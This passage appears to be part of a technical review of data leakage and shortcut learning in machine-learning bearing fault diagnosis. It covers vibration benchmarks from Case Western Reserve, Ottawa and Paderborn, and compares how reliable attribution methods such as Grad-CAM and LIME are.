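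Vieira and colleagues answered the objection as they did in the simulation, by changing only the test set. They sorted drive-end recordings into 12 groups, one for each combination of load and pit size. A group contains three recordings, one for each type of fault. They trained a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the signal, on a single group. Then they tested it on different bearings, on the same bearings at the other three loads, and on a part of the training recordings that they had held back. They repeated this for all 12 groups and for three forms of input, with these average AUROCs:

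| Test recordings | Raw signal | Spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different bearings | 63.2% | 64.3% | 63.9% |
| Same bearings, other loads | 100% | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Held-back part of the training recordings | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows use the same trained model, so the training data can't explain the difference between them. After training on less than half a minute of vibration from three bearings, the network identified those bearings' faults with 100% accuracy at other loads, but it was only moderately better than guessing on other bearings. A researcher who split the data by load would have missed the second result.

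The test settles the objection about the training set, but the 37-point gap doesn't measure only the effect of a shortcut. With one bearing for each type of fault, a model can't learn from its training data to tell the fault from the bearing. A different bearing in these groups also has a different pit size, and the engineers had rebuilt the rig to install it. The network may have recognised the bearing itself, since *Challenges in the Practical Application of Data-Driven Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, a thesis, reports that individual bearing parts have their own signatures. It may equally have recognised the rebuilt rig, because a rig's resonances misled a network in an experiment at the bearing maker SKF.

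Vieira and colleagues examined the internal features of one of these networks, which they had trained on the 7-mil pits at a single load. On other bearings, its AUROC was 94.8% for inner-race faults, 78.7% for ball faults and 53.9% for outer-race faults, so its inner-race detector still worked well but its outer-race detector was barely better than chance. For each of the three detectors, they selected the 15 features with the largest weights and computed their values for one randomly chosen second of each recording.

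In this network, each bearing had its own pattern of features at every load. A genuine sign of a fault would be equally stable across loads, so comparing bearings with the same fault gives stronger evidence that the network recognised individual bearings. The features that mattered most for inner-race and outer-race faults took inconsistent values in other bearings with those faults. The features for ball faults were more consistent, though not specific to ball faults. The outer-race detector may also have failed partly because one of its two unseen bearings had the 14-mil pit, whose vibration is close to noise.

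### A full test on unseen bearings

Training on only three recordings puts a model at a severe disadvantage. To see how well models could do with more training data, Vieira and colleagues also trained them on 12 damaged bearings and tested them on the other six, with a different healthy bearing in each set. Over 100 such divisions of the data, the convolutional network had an average AUROC of 63.2% with raw signals, 70.9% with spectra and 74.5% with envelope spectra. A random forest reached 85.1%. Its inputs were five general statistics, such as kurtosis, and the heights of the envelope spectrum at the fault frequencies and their multiples up to the fifth.

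A classifier with an AUROC of 85.1% is far from usable as an alarm. With thresholds that catch 90% of the faults, the random forest would have a false-positive rate of 27% for inner-race faults, 35% for ball faults and 42% for outer-race faults. The results also varied with the choice of bearings, with a standard deviation of about nine points.

Vieira and colleagues suspect that the network did worse because it memorised the bearings, which is easy when there are so few. The random forest had fewer ways to do this because most of its inputs measured only the fault frequencies, which an engineer had calculated in advance. The drawback is that someone has to know the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions.

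Vieira and colleagues tried only one network design on these data, a fairly small one, so their result doesn't show that random forests are better than neural networks in general. Rosa and colleagues had reached 91.1% with a larger image network, although with the leak through the healthy bearings. The smaller design scored 79.4% with raw signals in their test, against 63.2% in the later test by Vieira and colleagues. The two studies trained it differently, so the leak may explain only part of that difference.

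The full test also helps a researcher choose a form of input. The network scored 11 points higher with envelope spectra than with raw signals. When the same bearings were in both the training and test sets, all three forms of input scored almost 100%, so a researcher would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

### Bearings recorded both healthy and faulty

A collection from the University of Ottawa has a different design. It covers 20 bearings, five for each of four fault types (inner race, outer race, ball and cage), all running at the same speed and load. The researchers recorded each bearing once healthy, once with a weak fault and once with a strong one.

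Vieira and colleagues repeated their fixed-model test on these data. They trained networks on the healthy and weak-fault recordings of 12 bearings and tested them on the other eight. Then they replaced the strong-fault recordings in the test set with ones from the training bearings. The AUROC rose from 87.3% to 90.2% with raw signals, from 90.2% to 94.2% with spectra and from 87.3% to 93.8% with envelope spectra. These gains of 3 to 6 points are small compared with the 37 points in the Case Western Reserve data. Testing on held-back parts of the training recordings still gave 99.9% or more, so the networks could memorise these recordings as well as the Case Western Reserve ones.

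The design of the collection explains much of this. Each training bearing appeared once in good condition and once with a weak fault, so its identity didn't predict the label. If it had appeared only in good condition, recognising it would have biased the networks towards the wrong answer.

But a bearing's identity still helps in naming its fault, because a bearing that develops an inner-race fault in this collection never develops any other kind. Suppose a model can identify the bearing but not its condition, and reports an inner-race fault for all three recordings of each of the five inner-race bearings. Of the 60 recordings, 10 have an inner-race fault. The model ranks each of these above the 45 recordings of other bearings and level with the five healthy recordings of the inner-race bearings. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is (45 + 2.5)/50, or 95%. The same model would score 50% at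 telling healthy from faulty.

The Ottawa results are also not fully comparable with the Case Western Reserve results, because Vieira and colleagues changed the entire Case Western Reserve test set but replaced only strong-fault recordings in the Ottawa one. Those make up 8 of the 24 test recordings, so at least two thirds still came from unseen bearings. Replacing every recording might have raised the scores further.

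With more variety to learn from, the neural network also did better than the random forest. In a full test on unseen Ottawa bearings, it had an AUROC of 93.1% with spectra, while the random forest had 85.6%, about the same as on the Case Western Reserve data.

### How common the flaw is

Three surveys, all cited or carried out by Vieira and colleagues, suggest that most published results in this field have the same weakness. Of the 41 papers using the Case Western Reserve data in a review of work from 2008 to 2020, 40 had a design that could reward a model for recognising similar recordings. Loca, a co-author of that research, adds in a thesis that researchers generally also chose their models' settings with the same examples they used for the final score.

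Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, examined 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that only six divided their data rigorously.

For 2025, Vieira and colleagues reviewed 18 papers themselves. They drew ten at random from one leading journal, *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, and added eight from elsewhere, so the 18 are not a random sample of the field. Eight papers split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one didn't explain its split. At least 17 of the 18 therefore used a method that lets the same bearing appear in both the training and test data. Those 17 all reported scores of 97% or more, and four of them reported 100% with a condition-wise split. The flaw probably inflates some scores more than others, since three of the nine condition-wise papers used the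 Ottawa data, where recognising the bearing helps less.

Some newer benchmarks try to prevent leakage with a looser rule than a bearing-wise split. In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Jachymczyk and Lalik define six fixed pairs of training and test data from the Case Western Reserve and Paderborn collections, and require every recording to stay on one side of the split. This prevents neighbouring segments of a recording from appearing in both training and test data, but the rule alone would still allow a model to be trained on a bearing at one load and tested on the same bearing at another. They report that some of the six tests are close to saturated, while others remain much harder.

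## The SKF experiment: recognising the test rig's resonances

With the Case Western Reserve data, a network scores lower on unseen bearings, but the drop doesn't show what it had recognised in the familiar ones. To find out, Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on these data at the bearing maker SKF, mapped which parts of the input mattered, and then altered the input to check the maps. *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* concludes that the networks had learned the resonances of the test rig instead of general signs of a defect.

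### Twelve classes with one bearing each

Liefstingh and colleagues cut the drive-end recordings into half-second pieces and turned each into a spectrogram, plotting time against frequency and showing the logarithm of the power as brightness. Each column of the spectrogram is computed from 256 measurements, or about 21 milliseconds, and a new column starts every 128 measurements. They resized each spectrogram to 112 by 112 pixels and rescaled its brightness to use the full range. They chose these settings to resemble those in earlier publications.

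The networks had to choose among 12 classes: healthy, four sizes of pit in a ball, four in the inner race and three in the outer race. Each faulty class came from a single bearing, so no split of the data could have tested the networks on an unseen bearing with the same fault.

Network A had about 70,000 trainable parameters. Network B, which followed a published design, had about 6.5 million. On a fixed split of the data, A's accuracy was 94.8% and B's was 96.9%. Over ten different splits, A averaged 94.6% and B 97.7%, with standard deviations of more than three percentage points, so B's lead may be due to chance.

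### How Grad-CAM computes its map

To see what the networks used, Liefstingh and colleagues applied Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a feature attribution method from image recognition. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. Let A^k_ij be the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and y^c the network's score for class c. Grad-CAM first works out how much the score would change if each value rose slightly, and averages this over the Z cells of the grid:

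α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

The result is a single weight for each feature map. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L^c_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k^c A^k_ij)

Suppose two feature maps have weights 2 and −1. A cell where their values are 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and lights up. A cell where their values are 1 and 4 gets 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which becomes 0.

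The method is fast, but averaging the gradients ignores the possibility that a pattern matters in one place and not in another, and setting negative totals to zero hides evidence against the class. The map's resolution is also limited to that of the layer. For network A, the map had 37 by 37 cells, each covering about 14 milliseconds and 160 Hz. An outer-race pit produces 107 knocks a second, or one every 9 milliseconds, so the map couldn't have picked out single knocks even if the network had used them.

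The maps led Liefstingh and colleagues to suspect that the classifier was relying on the horizontal bands in the spectrograms, which mark frequencies at which the structure resonates strongly throughout the recording.

### Removing the rhythm or the resonances

They tested this suspicion by changing the spectrograms in two ways. If K(f, t) is the power that the knocks would have without the structure, at frequency f and time t, and H is the transfer function, the spectrogram before the logarithm is roughly

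S(f, t) ≈ |H(f)|² K(f, t)

One change replaced every value in a row with the row's average over time. This leaves uniform horizontal stripes, which preserve the resonances but not the rhythm. The other change scaled each row to the same total energy before taking the logarithm. Since |H(f)|² is constant along a row, the scaling cancels it and leaves only the pattern over time.

Averaging over time barely affected accuracy, but scaling the rows left the networks only partly right on a few classes, and even those results were doubtful. In experiments that Liefstingh and colleagues mention only briefly, the network classified a spectrogram of random noise as a 21-mil outer-race pit with high confidence, so any correct answers in that class may have been a default response to a noisy picture.

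The two changes separate the rig from the fault less cleanly than the formula implies, because scaling the rows also cancels the average of K over time. If a sharp-edged pit puts twice as much energy above 3,000 Hz as a worn one, scaling removes that difference between the faults along with the rig's resonances.

The spectrograms also contained little of the rhythm of the knocks. They have a new column every 10.7 milliseconds, so half a second gives about 45 columns for some 53 outer-race knocks, and following the knocks would take at least two columns per knock. Slower patterns were available, such as the rise and fall in vibration as a pit on the inner race passes through the loaded side of the bearing once per turn, but the networks evidently classified the faults without them. The experiment shows what networks do with spectrograms of this kind, which were common in the field, but not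 whether they would ignore the knocks if the spectrograms showed them clearly.

### The repeat on SKF's own rig

Liefstingh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recordings from an SKF rig with a different bearing, the 6206. Its outer rings had engraved defects from 0.1 to 8 mm long, and the engineers recorded the bearings at four loads and four mounting angles, all at 1,500 revolutions a minute. The networks had to classify each recording by defect size or as having no defect.

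Averaging over time again changed performance little, while scaling the rows again reduced it drastically. This makes it less likely that the first finding was peculiar to the Case Western Reserve rig. However, both networks had an F1 score of zero for healthy bearings. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. It is zero only when the model identifies no example of the class correctly, so both networks called every healthy test recording damaged. Their overall F1 scores of 0.837 and 0.880 reflect an ability to tell these defects apart by size, which is of limited use in a model that can't recognise a healthy bearing.

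### Why a fall in accuracy is not enough

The fall after scaling the rows suggests that the networks depended on the rig, but there are other possible explanations. A defect can change the transfer function itself, as Liefstingh and colleagues concede, and other researchers have tracked growing damage through small changes in natural frequencies. If a pit lowers one resonance from 3,000 to 2,950 Hz, a network that detects the change has learned a real sign of the fault, but one that applies only to that housing. Liefstingh and colleagues reply that such information doesn't carry over to other machines, which is plausible, but they didn't test the networks on another machine.

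The altered spectrograms were also unlike anything in the training data, and a network can fail on unfamiliar input regardless of which features it normally relies on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised this objection to removal tests in general and illustrated it with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. When a model was retrained from scratch after each removal, deleting the 12 uninformative features did not reduce accuracy, but deleting informative ones did. Without retraining, accuracy can fall just because the input is unfamiliar.

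The benchmark's remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), is to delete the features that an attribution method rates highest, train a new model on what is left and measure how far accuracy falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers it one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation because every deletion needs a new model. But retraining measures how well a model can do the task without those features, which may not reflect how much the original model relied on them. In the collection where every faulty recording contains mains hum, a model that relied entirely on the hum would fail without it, but a new model trained on recordings without the hum could learn the knocks and score just as well. ROAR would then suggest that the hum was unimportant, even though the original model depended on it.

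ROAR also seems to be biased towards blurry attribution maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed attribution maps without using the model or the data, so the processing couldn't add information about the model. The processed maps still often got better ROAR scores.

The most robust part of the SKF evidence is that averaging each spectrogram over time barely affected how well the networks sorted them into 12 classes. The averaged spectrograms were unfamiliar, since no training example consisted of uniform stripes. Unfamiliar input can easily cause errors, but it is very unlikely to cause consistently correct answers. The average frequency profile was therefore enough for these networks.

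There is weaker evidence that the profile came from the rig. When Liefstingh and colleagues grouped the Grad-CAM maps for a given defect by their patterns, the groups matched the positions of the sensors. The defect was the same, so the differences must have come from the path between the bearing and the sensor. The networks had apparently learned a separate profile of each class for each sensor, without learning what the profiles had in common. However, different spectrograms would probably give somewhat different maps in any network.

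The network's response to random noise is little evidence of which cue it normally uses, because a classifier with 12 possible answers has to give one of them whatever the input. The result does show that the network's confidence is not a reliable sign that a fault is present.

Swapping profiles would have been more informative than deleting them. If the researchers had replaced the average profile of a ball-fault recording with that of an inner-race fault, and the network had then classified it as that particular inner-race fault, the unfamiliarity of the altered recording could hardly explain the result. The swap still wouldn't show whether the fault or the rig had shaped the profile. That would require recording the same damaged bearing in two rigs.

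### Maps of signals with a known answer

The SKF study also depends on Grad-CAM, and on real recordings nobody knows what a correct map would look like. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-Based Fault Detection*, got round this by making signals with a known difference between the classes. The main component was a tone of steadily rising pitch, like a machine speeding up. In one class they clipped its peaks, which adds overtones at multiples of its frequency. Both classes also contained the same two constant tones, which a good map should ignore. A convolutional network classified the signals with 100% accuracy, and they compared three attribution methods on it:

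- Grad-CAM ignored the constant tones and found the overtones in the clipped class. In the unclipped class it highlighted regions with nothing relevant in them, and its map correlated negatively with the right answer.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs layer by layer, marked the overtones but also the constant tones. It highlighted nearly everything that was loud.
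- LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) alters parts of the input many times and fits a simple model to the effects. Mey and Neufeld's version replaced frequency bands with the same bands from the other class. It found the right region in both classes, but only as a broad band, and it gave one map for a whole class instead of one for each recording.

The SKF experiment used recordings of a motor shaft with and without an unbalanced weight. An imbalance shakes the machine once per turn, so its main sign should move up in frequency as the shaft speeds up, while resonances stay at the same frequencies. The network was 99.66% accurate. For recordings with the imbalance, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the lines that moved with the shaft speed, but relevance propagation mainly highlighted the constant ones.

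This matters for the SKF study because, judged by one method, the network would seem to have learned the physics of imbalance, while judged by the other, the same network would seem to have learned the rig's resonances. When Mey and Neufeld rescaled the frequency axis by the shaft speed and trained another network, relevance propagation clearly marked the first two multiples of the shaft speed and Grad-CAM became less informative. An attribution map can suggest what to test, as it did at SKF, but on its own it is poor evidence of a shortcut.

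Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, found another gap using simulated vibration. Each of their three classes had its own component, and all three shared one that was useless for classification. Their network was 99.98% accurate. Masking parts of a recording of the second fault revealed that fault's component. It missed the other half of the evidence, the absence of the first fault's component, because a component that isn't in the recording can't be masked.

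The solution measures the effect of each part of the input on the output twice, first by replacing the part with the corresponding part of other recordings, then by inserting it into those recordings, and averages the two results. This approximates SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features. With d features, the number of combinations grows as 2^d, whereas the approximation needs a number of steps proportional to d. The problem it addresses is relevant to any test that only deletes parts of the input, particularly for healthy machines, which a model may recognise by the absence of damage.

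### Checking maps against the model's behaviour

The correct map isn't known for real machines, so researchers usually check a map by removing what it highlights. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) did this with vibration spectrograms and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients as the input changes step by step from a blank to the actual recording. Hiding the highest-rated parts affected the classifier's confidence more than hiding random parts. The result is encouraging, but a rather inaccurate map could also pass this test.

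Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, set a harder one. They divided the spectrum of machine sounds into five bands, each 1,600 Hz wide, and compared the importance that each method gave a band with the change in a detector's output when they removed it. They included SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and occlusion, which hides one small patch at a time. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly:

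| Method | All 14 machine types | Bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.889 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.054 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.424 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.311 |

For bearings, Grad-CAM did no better than a random ordering of the bands. Its correlations ranged from −0.253 for a toy train to 0.922 for a toy car, so a good result on one machine is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Buck and colleagues point out that occlusion had an advantage because, like the test, it removes parts of the input. The test is also coarse, since it only measures whether a method can find the right fifth of the spectrum.

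They also retrained the detector with one band removed at a time. Removing everything above 6,400 Hz raised the average AUROC from 73.5% to 76.8% on one group of machines and lowered it from 72% to 69% on another. A band can therefore influence a model while making it worse, and a map that highlights such a band correctly shows its influence.

Removal tests can also be wrong. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) applied them to artificial signals with known features. The tests often rated the maps for one class as better when the maps for the other class matched the known features more closely.

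### Stable maps and plausible ones

Consistent maps are a weak reason to trust an explanation method. *Fault Detection in Induction Machines Using Learning Models* applied LIME and Integrated Gradients to spectrum images from motors and found no consistent patterns within a class. Plain gradient maps looked much more coherent, and the paper counted this in their favour. But *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a network for inspecting silicon wafers whose Grad-CAM maps had almost the same blob in the upper left corner for every wafer, whatever its defect, which made them useless for locating anything.

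*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using networks that predict how many flights a jet engine has left from simulated sensor data. Adding a little noise to the input hardly changed the maps, with rank correlations of about 0.98 for all three methods tested. One method used a transformer's attention weights, which set how much each moment in the input counts. Removing the 20% of the input with the highest attention weights changed the prediction by only 13 flights, compared with about 35 for the top 20% under Integrated Gradients and under occlusion.

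Retraining the same network design from a different random start also changed the maps considerably. The correlation between the old and new maps was 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. It isn't clear whether the methods were unreliable or the two networks used different cues, but either way, a map of one trained network is weak evidence about which cues another network of the same design uses.

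In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) returned to the Case Western Reserve data with a method that groups a network's internal patterns and finds the frequencies behind each group. The strongest group in their network corresponded to a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz, and others to bands around 800 to 1,000 Hz. They describe these as characteristic fault frequencies, but 2,000 Hz is far above the rate of the knocks and is much more likely to be a frequency at which the structure rings. If so, they found the same kind of feature as the SKF study, using a different method and a different network that worked from the raw signal.

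Reliance on 2,000 Hz doesn't prove that the network took a shortcut. A model that measured the rate of ringing bursts at 2,000 Hz would also rely on that frequency, and envelope analysis starts by selecting a band like this. An ordinary frequency map can't distinguish such a model from one that recognises the housing by its ringing. Attribution on the envelope spectrum shows which burst rates the model uses. *CS-SHAP* (2025) uses two frequency axes, one for the ringing and one for the rate at which it rises and falls. If a model measures the rate of outer-race knocks, its attribution should be high where 2,000 Hz on the first axis meets 107 Hz on the second.

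An engineer still has to judge whether the bright spot on an attribution map is close enough to the right place. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out that the map contains no theoretical value to check it against, and proposes a model that outputs a fault frequency with each diagnosis. Anyone who knows the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions can compare that frequency with the one the formula gives.

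## The Paderborn data: new speeds, new loads and real damage

Researchers can't use the Case Western Reserve recordings to test a classifier on a large change of speed, because the motor slowed by less than 4% between loads. All of the damage in those recordings is also artificial. In a collection from Paderborn University in Germany, one of the four settings is 40% slower than the others, and some of the bearings developed their damage while running. The collection has several bearings for each type of fault, so researchers can test a model on bearings that weren't in its training data.

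### Thirty-two bearings at four settings

*Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, 2016) describes 32 ball bearings, all size 6203. Six are healthy and 12 have artificial damage to the inner or outer ring. The engineers cut trenches with electrical discharges, drilled holes, and roughened some rings by hand with an electric engraver. The engraved patches look more like natural pits, which lack the abrupt edges of a trench or a hole.

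To get natural damage, the Paderborn researchers ran 108 bearings under excessive load with thin oil. Eighteen developed damage, mostly pits from metal fatigue and dents from debris, and 14 of these are in the collection. None had a damaged ball, so the collection covers only ring faults. The six healthy bearings had already run for anywhere from one hour to more than 50, which makes it harder for a model to treat ordinary use as a sign of damage.

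The basic setting is 1,500 revolutions a minute, a load torque of 0.7 newton-metres and a radial force of 1,000 newtons on the bearing. Each of the other three settings lowers one of these values: the speed to 900 revolutions a minute, the torque to 0.1 newton-metres or the force to 400 newtons. The engineers made 20 four-second recordings of every bearing at every setting, measuring vibration and motor current 64,000 times a second. The resulting 2,560 recordings come from only 32 bearings.

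### Familiar bearings at a new setting

Vieira and colleagues repeated their fixed-model test on 17 of these bearings: the six healthy ones, five with natural damage to the outer ring and six with natural damage to the inner ring. They trained a network on some of the bearings at three of the four settings, using 15 of the 20 recordings at each setting and the first three quarters of each recording. Then they changed only the test recordings. Over 20 divisions of the data, the average AUROCs were:

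| Test recordings | Raw signal | Spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different bearings | 54.3% | 61.3% | 77.0% |
| Same bearings, fourth setting | 86.9% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| Same bearings and settings, repeat recordings | 98.6% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Held-back part of the training recordings | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |

With raw signals, the network classified repeat recordings of the training bearings almost perfectly, but did barely better than guessing on other bearings. It was as accurate on the repeat recordings as on held-back segments of the training recordings, so splitting the data by repetition is no stricter a test than splitting it by segment.

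Envelope spectra raised the AUROC on different bearings by 23 points and narrowed the gap between different bearings and a new setting from 33 points to 11. A researcher who tested only at a new setting would have missed this advantage, because ordinary spectra had the highest average in that test. On different bearings, ordinary spectra scored 16 points lower than envelope spectra.

In a fuller test, Vieira and colleagues tuned the network and trained it on all four settings. Its average AUROC on unseen bearings was 55.1% with raw signals, 63.9% with spectra and 79.6% with envelope spectra. Unlike on the Case Western Reserve data, the best version of the network beat a random forest, which reached 69.8%. But even that version would work poorly as an alarm, because thresholds that catch 90% of the faults would give false-positive rates of 24% for inner-ring faults and 60% for outer-ring faults.

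The network fitted its training recordings almost perfectly, so it wasn't too small for the task. Its score on unseen bearings rose steadily with the number of training bearings, which suggests that the shortage of bearings was the main limit.

### What a change of setting leaves unchanged

A network can pass a test at a new speed by relying on a trait of one damaged bearing, even though the change in speed alters the signal. On a 6203 bearing, a pit in the outer ring causes about 76 knocks a second at 1,500 revolutions a minute and 46 at 900, but the structure rings at much the same frequencies at both speeds. Suppose one damaged bearing sits in its housing in a way that produces strong ringing at 3,000 Hz, and a network learns that such ringing means an outer-ring fault. The network will be right at both speeds, since the same bearing still has the same fault. Another bearing with an outer-ring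 fault may ring differently, and the network will then miss the fault.

The fourth setting also often repeats a speed used in training. Three of the four settings run at 1,500 revolutions a minute, so when the test uses the low-torque or low-force setting, the network has already trained on the same bearings at the same speed, and the fault frequencies are unchanged.

Vieira and colleagues report one average for all the settings, so a large difference between settings might not be visible. With envelope spectra, the average was 87.8% and the standard deviation between divisions was 18.5 points. A network would produce both figures if each setting was the test equally often and it scored 98.5% when the speed was familiar and 55.8% when it was new. This is only one possibility, because differences between bearings could produce the same spread. Still, the results are better evidence that networks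 recognise bearings under a new load than that they recognise them at a much lower speed.

Some studies go further and train the classifier to recognise individual bearings. *Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (2023) trains a network on labelled recordings from one Paderborn setting and adapts it to another using unlabelled recordings. It defines its 13 classes by the codes of individual bearings. This setup can measure how well a method works at a new speed or load, but not whether it can diagnose a bearing from outside the collection.

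### Moving attributions to the envelope spectrum

Test scores give only indirect evidence of what a network uses. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* looked for more direct evidence by measuring how much networks relied on the rate of the knocks. They took raw vibration as input, so the researchers first had to express the networks' attributions in terms of the envelope spectrum.

The Hilbert transform splits a signal x(t) into its envelope a(t) and its phase r(t), with x(t) = a(t) cos r(t). The phase describes the fast oscillation inside the envelope. A Fourier transform F turns the envelope into its spectrum z. These steps are reversible, so anyone who has z and r can rebuild the original signal:

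x = F⁻¹(z) cos r

The researchers put this conversion in front of the trained network f:

g(z) = f(F⁻¹(z) cos r)

The combined model g gives the same output as f, but its inputs are the frequencies of the envelope spectrum, so an attribution method can score each one. With r held fixed, the conversion is linear and acts like an extra layer at the front of the network, which doesn't need retraining.

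The next step is to calculate how much of the attribution falls on the fault frequency and its multiples. If sᵢ is the score of frequency i, and I is the set of frequencies within 2% of the outer-ring fault frequency or one of its ten harmonics, then

share = Σ_{i in I} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|

Suppose two frequencies in I have scores of 4 and 2, and four frequencies outside I have scores of 1 each. The share is 6/10, or 60%. At 1,500 revolutions a minute, I covers only about 200 of the 32,000 Hz in the envelope spectrum, so many tiny scores elsewhere can add up and make the share small. The researchers therefore also compared the sum of the squared scores inside I with the sum outside it, which gives tiny scores less weight. In the example, the ratio is 20 to 4, or about 7 decibels. A negative value means that the frequencies outside I have the larger sum of squares.

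These attributions hold the phase fixed, and the phase contains the pitch of the ringing, so they can show which rhythms a network uses but not which resonances.

### From artificial damage to real damage and a new speed

Three networks were trained to distinguish healthy bearings from ones with outer-ring damage. One was convolutional, and another was fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The third was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the signal in order and carries information forward. The training data were quarter-second pieces of recordings from healthy and artificially damaged bearings running at 1,500 revolutions a minute. One test set had natural damage at the same speed, and another had it at 900 revolutions a minute.

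For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple rule that reports a fault when the fault frequency and its harmonics contain more than a certain share of the energy in the envelope spectrum. They chose the best threshold for each data set using its labels, an advantage that the networks didn't have. Recall is the share of faults that a model catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Each cell gives recall first and then precision:

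| Model | Artificial damage, 1,500 rpm (training) | Real damage, 1,500 rpm | Real damage, 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.9%, 99.2% | 95.6%, 98.8% | 58.1%, 99.4% |
| LSTM | 99.3%, 99.5% | 81.4%, 99.1% | 52.4%, 99.6% |
| Fully connected | 99.6%, 98.0% | 63.9%, 95.8% | 46.2%, 48.7% |
| Simple rule | 81.5%, 94.9% | 75.1%, 70.1% | 84.4%, 65.7% |

The convolutional network's recall fell by about four percentage points when it was tested on real damage, and by another 37 when the speed was also lower. The training data included no naturally damaged bearings, so the network couldn't have detected these faults by memorizing the bearings. But there were only five such bearings, so a recall of 58% could mean that the network missed some faults in all of them or nearly all the faults in two.

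The precision figures are less reliable, because the networks had probably trained on the same healthy bearings used in the tests. At 1,500 revolutions a minute, six healthy bearings supply 5,760 quarter-second pieces and five supply 4,800. The training set had about 5,250 healthy pieces, so it must have included all six bearings unless pieces overlapped. A network could then have avoided false alarms by recognising those bearings.

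At 900 revolutions a minute, the simple rule did about as well as the best network. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.74 for the rule and 0.73 for the convolutional network. The rule caught many more faults than the network, but a third of its alarms were false. The rule also used the shaft speed, which the network lacked, to calculate the expected fault frequency.

Lessmeier and colleagues had less success moving from artificial to real damage. They trained seven methods on vibration features from healthy and artificially damaged bearings. On naturally damaged bearings, the individual methods were 62 to 66% accurate, and a majority vote among them was 75% accurate. The majority vote produced no confusion between healthy and damaged bearings. Its only errors were 55 of the 100 recordings of outer-ring damage, which were classified as inner-ring damage.

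These results are compatible, because the networks in the other study did not have to identify which ring was damaged. Training on artificial damage may be enough to detect a fault but not to locate it. The evidence on detection is thin, though, since the test by Lessmeier and colleagues included only one healthy bearing.

### How well the attributions anticipated the results

All three networks had a recall of more than 99% on the training data, so those scores gave little reason to prefer one over the others. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* applied four attribution methods to 200 training pieces that each network had classified as faulty. On faults that the simple rule could also detect, the convolutional network relied most on the fault frequencies, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. The networks' recall on real damage followed the same order.

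This is encouraging because the measure needed no recordings of real damage. But the sample was only three networks. Three networks can be ordered in six ways, so a measure unrelated to performance would give the correct order one time in six.

The measure was less informative about the new speed. It again ranked the networks correctly by recall, but the ranking didn't indicate that even the best network would miss about four faults in ten. The researchers also repeated the measurement on pieces recorded at 900 revolutions a minute. All the values were low, though higher for the two networks that kept a high precision. The repeat measurement used only pieces that a network had already classified as faulty, so it couldn't explain the faults that the networks missed.

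The low values may also result from the spectrum's coarse frequency steps, which are 4 Hz apart for a quarter-second piece. At 900 revolutions a minute, the fault frequency is 45.8 Hz, and the 2% band around it runs from 44.9 to 46.7 Hz. If applied strictly, the band would contain no steps, because the nearest are at 44 and 48 Hz.

All three networks relied much less on the fault frequencies in recordings of faults that the simple rule missed. They used something else to separate these recordings from healthy ones, but the measure can't show whether it was a shortcut.

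A companion study, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, tested how networks respond to the knocks in another way. The researchers simulated vibrations with knocks at the fault frequency and others with knocks at random rates. They looked for a direction in each network's internal features that separated the two kinds, then checked how often a small step in that direction raised the network's score for the fault. Only two of five network designs separated the simulated vibrations well enough for the check to be informative. Their results on artificial damage were inconclusive. On real damage, one of the two gave such uneven results that the researchers suspected a flaw in the model.

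In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, the network predicts a fault frequency along with each diagnosis. For the Paderborn bearings at 1,500 revolutions a minute, the theoretical frequency is 76.32 Hz for an outer-ring fault and 123.68 Hz for an inner-ring fault. On two data sets, the gap between the predicted and theoretical frequencies separated wrong diagnoses from right ones with AUROCs of 97.0% and 87.1%. The network's ordinary confidence separated them better, with AUROCs of 98.3% and 96.9%.

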